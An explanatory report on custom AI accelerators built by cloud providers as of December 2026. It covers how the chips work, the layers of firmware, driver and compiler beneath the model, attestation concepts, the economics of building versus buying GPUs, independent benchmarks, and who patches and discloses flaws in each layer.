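# Custom AI chips built by cloud providers: security, responsibility and outside verification

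## What a custom AI chip is and what lies beneath the software

A custom AI chip is an accelerator that a cloud provider designs, usually with partners, for its own data centres. An accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of machine learning much faster than the general-purpose processor in an ordinary server. The most familiar accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and AMD sell on the open market, so the industry calls them merchant GPUs. Custom chips include Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Amazon's Trainium, Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, unveiled one named Jalapeño in June 2026. They are a type of application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip for one kind of work. According to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), Nvidia still held about 70% of the market for AI chips in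 the spring of 2026. The article also gives a forecast that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026.

Cloud providers build their own AI chips because they want cheaper computing and less dependence on Nvidia. They now control the chip and the software inside it, which a GPU maker used to supply, so anyone who gives them a model or private data relies on them for both.

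### What the chip does

A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers called weights. To produce each piece of text, the computer multiplies lists of numbers by those tables and adds up the products. For a table W and a list x, the first output is y₁ = W₁₁x₁ + W₁₂x₂ + W₁₃x₃ and so on, and the other outputs follow the same pattern. Each step is simple, but there are an enormous number of them, and an ordinary processor spends much of its time and energy fetching numbers from memory.

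The TPU reduces memory reads with a *systolic array*, a grid of small arithmetic units that numbers flow through. According to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, the chip reads the data once and passes it through thousands of these units, which accumulate the results without returning to memory at each step. The grids in Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, measure 256 by 256. Multiplying two tables of that size takes 256³, or about 16.8 million, multiplications. A processor that fetched both factors every time would read memory about 33.6 million times. The grid needs each of the 131,072 entries only once, which is 256 times fewer reads. Accelerators also save by using short numbers, of 16, 8 or even 4 bits, where scientific computing typically uses 64.

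A custom chip differs from a merchant GPU more in who it is for than in its arithmetic, since current GPUs also have matrix units. Nvidia has to satisfy thousands of buyers with different programs, and any of them can take a GPU apart. A custom chip only has to suit its owner's workloads and data centres, and most outsiders who use one rent time on it over a network.

### One request, layer by layer

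The diagram shows what a question passes through when a customer of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sends it to a model running on Trainium3. The host is the ordinary server that the accelerators are attached to.

```
HOST SERVER                        ACCELERATOR

serving program, framework
compiler
runtime and driver  ----------->   firmware
operating system                   arithmetic units
processor and memory               memory (HBM, SRAM)
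                                   links  <---->  other accelerators

MANAGEMENT CONTROLLER
power, restarts and firmware updates for the whole server
```

The question arrives on the host, where a serving program turns the text into numbers. Engineers wrote the model in a *framework*, a programming library such as PyTorch or JAX. Framework code specifies an operation, such as multiplying two tables, but not how a particular chip should carry it out. The *compiler* determines that, usually before any customer's question arrives. On a TPU the compiler is XLA; on Trainium it is part of a toolkit called Neuron. Each Trainium3 core has 32 megabytes of fast on-chip memory, which the compiler manages explicitly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator*, whereas many processors leave this job to a hardware cache. Engineers who want more control can bypass the framework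 with the Neuron Kernel Interface, which gives access to the chip's instructions, memory and scheduling, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers*.

AWS also advertises deterministic compilation for Trainium, meaning that the same code should yield the same program every time. An outsider can match a program's fingerprint to its source code only if compiling the code again gives an identical result.

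A *driver*, the part of the host's software that handles one kind of device, then puts the compiled program and the question's numbers where the accelerator can reach them and signals it to start. The accelerator also has *firmware*, software stored in the device that starts it up, sets its clocks and voltages, gets its memory working and reports its faults. Firmware runs before any of the customer's code and below the operating system, so customers cannot inspect it directly. A malicious change to the firmware could be very hard to notice from the software running above it.

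Memory speed limits how fast the chip can do its arithmetic. Trainium3 has 144 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor, and can read it at 4.9 terabytes per second. The chip has to read the model's weights again for every token (a word or part of one) it generates. If the weights filled the memory, reading them would take about 29 milliseconds (144 ÷ 4,900 of a second) per token, which limits one conversation to about 34 tokens a second. Operators get past this limit by spreading a model over many chips and by using models that need only part of their weights at each step.

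In December 2026 Amazon tried a more direct way around it with a second chip, Trainium3SR, which has no HBM. It holds the model in SRAM, a much faster kind of memory on the chip. According to Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4*, a full system has 512 gigabytes of SRAM and reads it at 41 petabytes per second, so one pass over all of it takes about 12 microseconds. The practical gain is much smaller than the memory speed alone would allow. By Amazon's figures, its model Ergo goes from just over 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone to as many as 2,200 on the combined system.

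The combined system uses two kinds of chip to answer a question. Trainium3 processes the question and builds up the model's working memory of the conversation, and Trainium3SR then generates the answer. The content of the conversation therefore has to cross a *link* between chips, so a promise to keep a chip's memory private is incomplete unless it also covers the links. Large models need links in any case. One AWS UltraServer, a group of servers that works as a single machine, joins up to 144 Trainium3 chips, and Google plans units of 9,600 chips for its coming TPU 8t. Amazon is designing its next chip, Trainium4, to support Nvidia's NVLink Fusion links, so a GPU vendor may again supply part of this layer.

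The *host* is the processor that sends data to the accelerator and handles the data before and after. It can come from the accelerator's designer or from another company. Google pairs its TPU 8t and 8i with its own Axion processor but chose AMD's EPYC for the 8tx, the version for confidential work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. Trainium3 works with Amazon's Graviton processor or Intel's Xeon. OpenAI also chose AMD processors for Jalapeño's hosts, a choice that its head of hardware, Richard Ho, called "pragmatic" in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts*.

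The lowest layer is the *management controller*, a small separate computer on the server's board. Administrators use it to switch the server on and off and to install firmware, even while the main operating system is down. Customers never see it, but whoever controls it can change the other layers' startup code. AWS servers also have Nitro cards, which take over network work from the host processor, so the customer's question and the answer pass through one more piece of Amazon hardware.

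"Below the GPU layer" refers to the lower part of this stack. In a server with merchant GPUs, the GPU maker designs the accelerator and its links and writes the compiler, driver and firmware. The cloud provider buys these and runs the host, the network and the building. With a custom chip, the provider also takes over the GPU maker's part. Customers can inspect some of the upper software, since XLA is open source and so is TorchNeuron, Amazon's tool for running PyTorch programs on Trainium (Infobae, *Amazon venderá desde fines de 2027 sus chips de inteligencia artificial*, 2026). But they can learn little from that code about the firmware and silicon, where there is no longer a second company between the provider and their data.

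### Terms for checking the lower layers

A check near the top of the stack proves little if something beneath it can't be trusted, so engineers start from one small part at the bottom and work upwards. The terms for these steps are easiest to learn from an example in which an intruder has replaced an accelerator's firmware with a version that copies model weights to another machine.

The *root of trust* is the small piece of hardware that everyone has to assume is correct and that all other checks start from. Often it is a small amount of code that the factory wrote permanently into the chip, along with a key for checking signatures. An intruder who can alter that code can defeat every later check, because they all depend on it.

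*Secure boot* is a start-up process in which each piece of code must carry a valid signature before it runs. If someone replaces the firmware with a version the manufacturer hasn't signed, code in the chip refuses to load it. Secure boot does not protect against bad firmware that the manufacturer did sign, and for a custom chip the signer may well be the company that operates it.

*Measured boot* records a cryptographic fingerprint of each piece of code as it loads, but does not block any code. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if the code changes. The intruder's firmware would still run, but its fingerprint would already be in a record that the firmware cannot rewrite.

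*Attestation* gives an outside party a signed report from the hardware that identifies the device and the code it has loaded. Before uploading a model, a customer sends the chip a random number so that an old report cannot be replayed. The chip signs the number together with the fingerprints of its loaded code, using a key that never leaves the hardware. The customer compares the result with the *reference value*, the fingerprint that the approved code should produce, and does not upload the model if they differ. If the operator publishes the reference value, a match proves that the chip runs the code the operator approved, but not that the code is harmless.

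A *trusted execution environment* is an area of a processor whose memory the rest of the machine, including the operator's software, cannot read. Google's Private AI Compute, a service for handling sensitive AI requests, uses one on AMD processors for the work it runs on ordinary servers. An administrator who copied that memory from outside would get only encrypted data.

The *trusted computing base* is everything that must work as promised for a security guarantee to hold. For the AMD environment, it includes AMD's processor and firmware and the program inside, but not Google's operating system. Once the work moves to a TPU, it also includes Google's own chip and firmware, so excluding Google's operating system no longer removes the need to trust Google.

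### The chip families in December 2026

A company's "own" chip is usually the work of several firms. For Jalapeño, for example, OpenAI supplied the requirements and the architecture. Broadcom, an American chip company, handled implementation, networking and manufacturing, and Celestica worked on the boards and racks, according to Verdict's *OpenAI partners with Broadcom to launch Jalapeño intelligence chip*. The factory belongs to TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, according to The Tech Portal's *OpenAI reveals its first in-house AI inference chip ‘Jalapeño’ developed with Broadcom* (2026). Most of the industry works this way. According to Tom's Hardware's May overview, Broadcom and its rival Marvell together hold roughly 95% of the business of co-designing custom AI chips, and TSMC is the manufacturer for all five companies.

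AI now does some of the design work too. Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR* reports that Amazon used teams of AI agents to run hundreds of circuit experiments in parallel, with automatic checks that each design worked, and in about a week got a circuit that was nearly 30% more energy-efficient. Checking that a circuit does its job does not rule out that it also does something else.

| Chips | Designer | Partners | Manufacturer | Who can use them |
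|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU 8t (training), 8i (inference), 8tx (confidential inference), 8i Max (long inputs) | Google | Broadcom and MediaTek on the previous generation | TSMC | Google Cloud customers, once available; all four "coming soon" |
| Amazon Trainium3, Trainium3SR, Trainium4 | Annapurna Labs, which Amazon owns | Marvell, on the Trainium line | TSMC | Trainium3: AWS customers. Trainium3SR: limited preview. Trainium4: due in the second half of 2027 |
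| Microsoft Maia 200, Maia 300 | Microsoft | Marvell, on the Maia line | TSMC (in talks over Maia 300) | Microsoft, for its own services; Maia 300 due from 2027 |
| Meta MTIA 100 to 500 | Meta | Broadcom | TSMC | Meta, for its own apps; the MTIA 500 due in 2027 |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | OpenAI | Broadcom, Celestica | TSMC | OpenAI |

Inference, in the table, means running a finished model to get answers, as opposed to training it.

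Cloud providers announce chips well before customers can use them. None of the eighth-generation TPUs is available yet, so a customer who rents a TPU in December 2026 gets Ironwood or an older generation. In December 2025, Amazon announced Trainium4 for late 2026 or early 2027. It is now due in the second half of 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Amazon unveils new open-weight AI model, faster chip at annual conference* (2026), though with a higher target of ten times Trainium3's computing power. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 300 AI Chip* reports that Microsoft's Maia 200 already runs Microsoft 365 Copilot and OpenAI models, but that Nvidia hardware still handles most of the Copilot-related work.

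The last column is also the least settled. Google has begun selling complete TPU systems to selected customers for their own data centres. Its parent, Alphabet, booked the first revenue from these contracts in the second quarter of 2026 and expects most of it in 2027, according to Hardwareluxx's *Aufbau zum NVIDIA-Konkurrenten*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, intends to do the same with Trainium from late 2027 but has given no prices. The buyer runs the building, and Google or Amazon becomes the outside supplier of the chip and its firmware, roughly as Nvidia is today.

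OpenAI may instead run its own chips in another company's building. It is in talks to install about 300 megawatts of its Jalapeño chips in a data centre that it would lease from SB Energy, a company backed by SoftBank, according to a report by The Information that Reuters could not immediately verify (CNA, *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips*).

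## Deciding whether to build a chip

A cloud provider that needs more accelerators can order GPUs and put them to work soon after they arrive. Nvidia's largest cloud customers took about a month to bring its newest system, Vera Rubin, into production, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). A provider that designs its own chip spends hundreds of millions of dollars before the first one works, and it can't be sure the chip will still suit the models people run by then. After that, it pays less for each chip than it would for a GPU, so the decision depends mostly on how many chips it will use.

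### Why Google and Amazon began

Google's chip programme began in 2013, when its engineers estimated that if people searched by voice for three minutes a day, speech recognition would double the computing demand on its data centres (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*). Meeting that demand with ordinary processors would have been very expensive, so Google bought GPUs for training and designed a chip for inference, aiming for ten times the GPUs' performance per dollar. The project took only 15 months, and the first TPU was running in Google's data centres in 2015.

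Amazon acquired the Israeli startup Annapurna Labs in 2015, and the team designed network security chips and general-purpose processors for AWS before it turned to AI chips, according to Weissberger's *Custom AI Chips*. One of those processors, Graviton, became the model for what Amazon wants from its AI chip Trainium. Almost all AWS work ran on Intel chips until Graviton appeared in 2018. In its 2026 letter to shareholders, Amazon claimed that Graviton had up to 40% better price-performance than Intel-type processors and that 98% of Amazon's thousand largest computing customers used it. Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent* reports Amazon's estimate that Graviton saved its customers $4.9 billion in the past year.

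### What speaks for building

The biggest attraction of building a chip is avoiding the GPU maker's margin. Nvidia kept 74.8% of its revenue as gross profit in the quarter to October 25, 2026, so a product it sold for $100 cost about $25 to make on average. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, spent $60.1 billion with Nvidia that quarter, and about $45 billion of that was gross profit if they paid the average margin. Building a chip saves a provider only part of the margin, because a design partner such as Broadcom also takes one and the provider has to pay its own engineers. Amazon still expects its Trainium chips, at scale, to save it "tens of billions of capex dollars per year" and to add several percentage points to its operating margin on inference.

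Securing supply is a weaker reason to build a chip than it looks. Chips with high-bandwidth memory need advanced packaging, which joins the processor and the memory stacks in one unit, and in 2026 packaging was scarcer than the chips themselves. Nvidia had secured about 60% of TSMC's main packaging line, Broadcom 15% and AMD 11%, according to Tom's Hardware's May overview. A provider that designs its chip with Broadcom therefore still depends on the same line, through Broadcom's smaller share. Memory is also scarce, and other buyers have to outbid Nvidia or wait. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, and the company attributed the latest jump mainly to multiyear memory contracts.

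A provider also knows what its chips will run. Meta runs inference for Facebook and Instagram on hundreds of thousands of its MTIA chips, and it controls the software and can predict the load. A chip that fits its workload well can make up for a lower top speed. Google's Ironwood TPU can do 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and Nvidia's Blackwell GPU can do about 5,000 trillion. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that TPUs sustain about 90% of their peak on transformers, the design behind most language models, while GPUs sustain 70% to 80%. At those rates, Ironwood would sustain roughly 4,150 trillion operations a second and Blackwell 3,500 to 4,000 trillion.

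Electricity also limits how much computing a provider can sell. AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025 and still could not serve all its customers. When a building can't get more power, a chip that does more work per watt lets the provider sell more computing from it. According to Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, Amazon promises that Trainium4 will be twice as power-efficient as Trainium3, though nobody outside the company can test that until the chip ships.

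A chip can pay for itself without replacing many GPUs. OpenAI saw its first chip mainly as leverage in negotiations with suppliers, according to The Decoder. A provider that spends about $24 billion a year with Nvidia, a tenth of what the hyperscalers spend, would save about $480 million a year if a credible alternative won it a 2% discount (an assumed figure). That is roughly the cost of designing one chip.

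The value of control is harder to estimate. A company that designs its own chip decides which features to include and when to ship the next generation, and it can fix its firmware and compiler without waiting for a vendor. Google used that freedom to link as many as 9,216 Ironwood chips into one system, while Nvidia's NVL72 racks connect 72 GPUs.

### What speaks against it

Estimates of the design cost vary widely. Reuters reported that designing one version of such a chip could cost about $500 million, a figure repeated in TechRadar's *Nvidia, look away! OpenAI is almost ready to deliver first prototype*. Software and supporting hardware could double that, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s secret weapon against Nvidia dependence takes shape*, which draws on the same reporting. International Business Strategies, a consultancy, estimated that a fairly large 2-nanometre chip would cost $725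 million to design, including $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, or checking the design before manufacture (Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*). According to Semiconductor Engineering, many widely quoted figures are too high because analysts extrapolated them from old industry data, and startups have since built advanced chips for much less. A range of $500 million to $1 billion is therefore cautious.

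A large budget doesn't guarantee that a chip will be ready on time. Engineers "tape out" a finished design, or send it to the factory for a first production run. That run costs tens of millions of dollars and typically takes about six months, and if the chip fails they have to find the fault and tape out again, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI finalising first custom chip design, says Reuters*. Microsoft's Maia 200 slipped by about six months after OpenAI asked for design changes that made the simulations unstable. Tesla spent years on Dojo, its chip for training AI, then disbanded the team in August 2025 and fell back on Nvidia hardware for training.

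The fastest teams take much less time. OpenAI went from initial design to tape-out of its Jalapeño chip in nine months, using its own models for some of the work. Adding a normal factory run would bring the total to about 15 months, as long as the first TPU took.

Even 15 months is a long time in AI, and models may change before the chip arrives. Microsoft reportedly designed its first Maia chip more for image processing than for generative AI, and the chip never ran production AI services at scale. Google's Ironwood has a milder version of this problem because it lacks native 4-bit arithmetic, so Nvidia's GPUs keep the lead wherever 4-bit numbers are accurate enough. Google added 4-bit support to the TPU 8i.

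Software problems last longer. Most AI developers have built on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. vLLM and SGLang, the two main open-source programs for serving language models, concentrate their launch-day support for new models on Nvidia chips (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026, *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*). Google is now on its third method of running vLLM on a TPU. The first collected PyTorch operations into batches for the compiler, and the second translated them into JAX, Google's framework. The newest, TorchTPU, lets PyTorch treat the TPU as a native device.

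Even with a good framework, someone has to tune the code for the chip. Making the new system run its first large model well took hundreds of engineering hours. In one typical fix, Google's engineers merged two exchanges of data between chips into one. This saved about 80 microseconds in each of 58 layers of the DeepSeek-V3 model, or 4.64 milliseconds each time the model ran. Nvidia's customers get much of this work from Nvidia and from each other, but a provider with its own chip has to do it or pay for it.

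### A break-even example

If a design programme costs F dollars and each chip saves s dollars over its life compared with the GPU it replaces, the programme pays for itself after F/s chips. F is $500 million to $1 billion, using the range above.

SemiAnalysis's figures give a value for s. Ibarra and colleagues put Google's *total cost of ownership* (TCO) for an Ironwood chip, which spreads the purchase price over the chip's life and adds the running costs, at $1.03 an hour. At that cost, and under heavy load, Ironwood produces 76.7% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU, although it is only about 5% faster. The B200 must therefore cost about $1.73 an hour (1.03 × 1.767 ÷ 1.052), or $0.70 more than Ironwood. Amazon gives its chips a useful life of five to six years. Over five years, or 43,800 hours, the saving is about $30,700 per chip, so a $500 million programme breaks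 even at about 16,300 chips.

This calculation rests on two assumptions, that the $1.03 leaves out the cost of the design programme and that one custom chip does the work of one GPU. The effect of the latter is easy to calculate. If the custom chip produces a fraction r of the GPU's output, the saving becomes

s = 43,800 × (1.73 × r − 1.03)

| Output compared with the GPU (assumed) | Saving per chip over five years | Chips needed to recover $500 million | Chips needed to recover $1 billion |
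|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $30,700 | 16,000 | 33,000 |
| 80% | $15,500 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
| 70% | $7,900 | 63,000 | 126,000 |
| 60% | $350 | 1.4 million | 2.9 million |

Below about 59.5%, the custom chip never pays for itself, however many the provider builds. Weak software, a poor match with new models or cheaper GPUs can move a programme down this table. A 20% fall in the B200's hourly cost has the same effect on the saving as a 20% loss of output. A six-month delay to 100,000 chips also costs the provider $0.70 an hour per chip for 4,380 hours, or about $307 million.

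Large providers can absorb these costs because they use so many chips. According to Amazon, Anthropic alone uses more than a million Trainium2 chips, and at that volume, saving $1,000 per chip would recover $1 billion. A company that needs 10,000 accelerators would lose money in every row. Each new generation also needs its own design budget, which adds up quickly for Meta because it plans a new MTIA chip about every six months.

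### What independent tests show

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, a public benchmark that measures how fast different accelerators serve the same models. It divides its analysts' estimate of each chip's hourly cost by the number of tokens the chip produces in an hour. In September 2026 Ibarra and colleagues published the first outside results for Ironwood. They ran the open model Qwen3.5 with 8-bit numbers and compared Ironwood with the B200 and its successor, the B300. The costs below are per million tokens and use what a large customer would pay for a TPU, not what Google pays.

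| Speed of service | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens a second for each user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Half of answers complete within 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |

Ironwood's advantage comes mostly from its lower hourly cost, since it is slower than the Nvidia chips over most of the range. The advantage was largest under heavy load, where Ironwood gave 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. But at that load, users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for the first token, compared with 3.75 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300. With a median response time of around 30 seconds, the B200 was cheaper.

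At medium response times, Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 delivered about 30% more per dollar than Google's Ironwood, even when Ironwood was priced at Google's own cost. The GB300 NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs that can use separate groups of chips to read a question and write the answer. Google already splits the work this way for its own services, but the software that outsiders use could not yet do it well.

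Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) reported Trainium3's results in late November in *AWS Challenger*. They replayed real coding-agent sessions and compared the cost at each speed of service. Trainium3 beat every other accelerator except Nvidia's Vera Rubin at every speed, though its wait for the first token could still be shorter. The exception matters because providers are now buying Vera Rubin. Nvidia sold nearly $20 billion of it in the chip's first quarter of production.

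The vendors helped with both tests. Google's engineers tuned the TPU software, and Trainium's architects taught the testers about the chip and helped validate the experiments. That is reasonable when few outsiders know the hardware, but it means the results show what each chip can do with expert help, which most customers won't have.

In an older test, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran Llama 3.3 70B on rented hardware and divided the rental price by the output. AIgazine reports that a million tokens cost $1.06 on Nvidia's H100 and $5.13 on Google's TPU v6e, the generation before Ironwood. Yet by Google's own benchmarks, the v6e offers about four times the H100's price-performance on language models. The rental price of the v6e includes Google's margin, but a customer choosing between the two chips would have paid that too. The result also depends on how well the software suited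 that one model.

SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* distinguishes what a chip costs its designer from what a customer pays, which helps in reading vendors' claims. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told investors in September 2026 that Google offers 80% better price-performance for inference and 2.7 times better for training (IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*). He gave no baseline for either figure. The inference figure is close to the 76.7% that SemiAnalysis found, but that result holds only at Google's own cost and under heavy load. At customer prices, the advantage over the B200 ranged from about 8% to 50%, and at some speeds there was none. InferenceX does not test training, so it can't be used to check the training figure.

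Amazon claims that Trainium2 was about 30% better on price-performance than comparable GPUs, and that Trainium3 is 30% to 40% better than Trainium2. The November test supports the general direction of these claims. Microsoft claims that Maia 200 delivers 30% more performance per dollar than the newest hardware in its own fleet. Chen and colleagues do not list Maia or Meta's MTIA among the chips on InferenceX, so the only figures for these two are the companies' own.

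### Why providers still buy GPUs

In December 2026, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, announced that the company would deploy two million more Nvidia GPUs over two years, or about 2,700 a day. AWS installs an AI chip of some kind every 14 seconds, or about 6,200 a day. If that pace holds and both figures count chips the same way, Nvidia will supply a little under half of AWS's new AI chips.

Amazon can benefit from building Trainium and still have good reason to buy Nvidia chips. Many customers have software that already runs on Nvidia chips and want to rent the same chips near the rest of their data. A GPU that earns more in rent than it costs adds to Amazon's profit, even if a Trainium chip would add more. Amazon also cannot make enough of its own chips. By the spring of 2026, Trainium2 had largely sold out and customers had reserved nearly all of Trainium3. Nvidia holds most of the packaging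 capacity, so a provider that refused to buy from it would have to turn customers away.

Others divide the work by type. Meta uses its own chips for inference and Nvidia's to train its most advanced models, and in February 2026 it extended its Nvidia contract to cover millions of chips. Microsoft intends to keep buying from Nvidia and AMD alongside its own Maia chips. Tom's Hardware's May overview cites a forecast that shipments of custom chips will grow 44.6% in 2026, against 16.1% for merchant GPUs. But the hyperscalers spent 71% more with Nvidia in the autumn quarter than a year earlier, so custom chips have so far supplemented GPU purchases.

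### Was security a motive?

The companies explain their AI chips almost entirely in terms of cost. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Jassy told investors in October 2026 that owning the chip gives AWS "structural cost advantages". In his letter to shareholders, he praises AWS's security as a separate reason to choose AWS and discusses Trainium in terms of price and margins. Investors would expect to hear about money, but Trainium's chief architect, Ron Diamant, also told the Wall Street Journal that "the main advantage at the end of the day is price performance."

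Better evidence comes from the chips that Google and Amazon designed with security in mind. In 2017 Google announced Titan, a small chip that checks a server's first start-up code and gives the machine a cryptographic identity. The same year, AWS introduced its complete Nitro system, which includes network cards and a separate security chip that protects the server's firmware. Cost also played a part in Nitro, since AWS can rent out the processor time that the cards free up.

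Google and Amazon didn't need their own accelerators for these protections, because Titan and Nitro work at the level of the server. Garman names Nitro's security as a reason to run Nvidia GPUs on AWS. If Amazon's main aim had been to protect customers' work, it could have kept buying GPUs and running them in Nitro servers, as it still does with millions of them.

A custom accelerator, unlike a separate chip beside it, lets its owner inspect and change the accelerator's own firmware and build in memory encryption or attestation without asking a vendor. Google is doing this with its confidential TPU 8tx, which it announced eleven years after the first TPU went into use.

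## Working out who is responsible for each layer

Someone who rents an accelerator depends on code in every layer beneath the model, and often on several companies. A table can show who is responsible for each layer, with a row for each layer and columns for who writes the code, who signs it so that the device will accept it, who installs fixes, who announces flaws, and what outsiders can inspect. Where no company has given an answer, the customer can enter "not announced" and ask about it before signing a contract.

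Each table covers one specific service because responsibility depends on how the customer rents the chip. In late April 2026, a Linux flaw known as Copy Fail became public. It let an ordinary user take full control of a machine, and related flaws followed in May. Customers who ran Trainium on a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating system, had to launch new machines from an updated image, according to AWS's *Ongoing updates on Copy.fail and variants* (2026). SageMaker, AWS's managed machine-learning service, can run training jobs on the same chips. Customers who used it for training did not have to do anything, because new jobs started on a patched system.

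### A merchant GPU rented from a cloud

Take an Nvidia GPU in an AWS virtual machine.

| Layer | Writes | Signs | Installs fixes | Announces flaws | Outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Nvidia | Nvidia | AWS; the customer, for the part that comes with the driver | Nvidia | The hardware, by buying one |
| Driver | Nvidia | Amazon, for its Linux packages | Customer | Nvidia and AWS | Source code of the part inside the Linux kernel |
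| Compiler and libraries | Nvidia | Nvidia | Customer | Nvidia | Mostly compiled code only |
| Host beneath the virtual machine | AWS | AWS | AWS | AWS | Very little |

The firmware row has two answers because some of a GPU's firmware is stored on the card and some ships with the driver, which loads it at start-up. A customer who never updates the driver therefore also keeps running the old version of the firmware that ships with it.

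A driver fix takes effect only after Nvidia writes it, Amazon packages it for its own version of Linux, and the customer installs the package. On May 26, 2026, two flaws in Nvidia's driver became public, either of which could let an attacker gain extra privileges and read or alter data. Amazon had fixed packages for one on June 8, 13 days later, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-24194* (2026), and for the other on July 24, 59 days after disclosure, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-24193* (2026). Customers who get drivers directly from Nvidia don't have to wait for Amazon's package, but they still have to install the fix themselves.

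Customers who use Nvidia GPUs through a cloud provider can hear about a flaw from both companies. When flaws turned up in Nvidia's container toolkit, which lets isolated programs use a GPU, AWS published its own warning, *Issue with NVIDIA Container Toolkit (CVE-2024-0132, CVE-2024-0133)* (2024), and released images with the patched version.

A server full of Nvidia GPUs can also contain the operator's own chips. Nellis reports in *Oracle expands chip supply deal with Nvidia, adds Google and Cerebras offerings* that Oracle will use its in-house Acceleron networking chips instead of some of Nvidia's in its next Nvidia systems. Oracle would have to fix any flaw in the Acceleron chips, so the table needs a row for the network too.

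### A custom chip rented from its designer

The table for Trainium has the same layers, but Amazon fills most of the cells.

| Layer | Writes | Signs | Installs fixes | Announces flaws | Outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Amazon | Amazon (inferred) | AWS; perhaps the customer, for any part that comes with the runtime | AWS, if it chooses to | Health reports, not the code |
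| Driver | AWS | AWS | Customer | AWS | Source code |
| Compiler and runtime | AWS | AWS | Customer | AWS | Some parts, such as TorchNeuron |
| Host beneath the virtual machine | AWS | AWS | AWS | AWS | Very little |

Cloud providers describe this division of work as *shared responsibility*. AWS is responsible for "security of the cloud" and the customer for "security in the cloud". AWS's *Nitro System security in context* lists what AWS protects as "the hardware, software, networking, and facilities that run AWS Cloud services". Accelerator firmware fits that description, although the list does not mention it.

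AWS writes the driver and includes it in the Neuron toolkit with the compiler and the runtime, according to AWS's *Neuron Software Maintenance policy*. But the driver runs inside the customer's virtual machine, so the customer has to install each update. *Two AWS bugs you'd never have heard about*, a post on the small software-patching blog Patch Day Alert, interprets the terms for another AWS toolkit the same way, with the customer responsible for deploying a fix once AWS has released it. So who installs a layer's patches depends on where the code runs, regardless of who wrote it.

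Google divides responsibility in a similar way. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* report that when researchers found flaws in the software that runs virtual machines on its hosts, Google repaired its servers while they were running, and customers did not have to restart anything. For the Copy Fail flaw, which also affected the Linux inside customers' own machines, Google told customers to update.

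To install a driver fix, a customer may also have to upgrade and retest other parts of the stack. Version 2.29 of the Neuron driver requires version 2.33 or later of the runtime, and programs on an older runtime fail at startup. AWS's *Component Release Notes for Neuron Runtime* lists this as a known issue. Customers on the first Inferentia chips, Amazon's earlier line for inference, have to stay on driver 2.21, which still receives security patches.

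The same release notes make it harder to separate firmware from the software above it. The runtime's August 2026 fixes include one for a hang in which firmware reported the wrong operation number, so at least some of the code on the chip's own controllers seems to come with software that the customer installs. Customers may want to ask AWS which parts do.

Since August, the driver has shown customers which parts of a Trainium2 or Trainium3 chip the firmware has flagged as unhealthy, including its memory, its links and the processor that runs firmware services. This helps operators find broken chips, but it would not expose firmware that works perfectly and also copies data.

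### Published flaws in Neuron and TPU software

AWS has published at least two security fixes for the Neuron driver. Until August 2022, ordinary programs on a customer's machine could reach control registers and data-transfer queues that AWS meant only for the driver. AWS closed that access and recommended that every customer upgrade, according to its *Neuron Driver Release Notes*. In November 2024 it fixed a flaw that let ordinary programs see the operating system's memory addresses or pass forged ones to the driver. An attacker might have been able to use the flaw to take control of the machine. AWS thanked an outside researcher, known as Cossack9989, for reporting it.

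Both flaws were in the driver, so they put the customer's own machine at risk. They matter most to a company that lets many of its own users share a Trainium machine. The November entry has no CVE number, the identifier that public catalogues assign to a known flaw. Companies often use these numbers to check automatically whether their software needs a patch, so such a check could miss this flaw.

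The public record is thinner for data-centre TPUs. None of the 42 bulletins that Google Cloud issued from February 20 to August 7, 2026, concerns a TPU, while three concern AMD's firmware. An outsider can't tell whether TPUs had no serious flaws in those months or had flaws that Google fixed without an announcement.

Google does announce flaws in a related chip, EdgeTPU, which goes into devices instead of data centres. The security company CertiK found two, and Google gave both CVE numbers in a June 2026 bulletin, rating one high and the other critical (CertiK's *AI Security Must Go Beyond the Model*). A likely reason for the difference is that device owners have to know when to update, while nobody outside Google needs that information to keep a rented TPU running.

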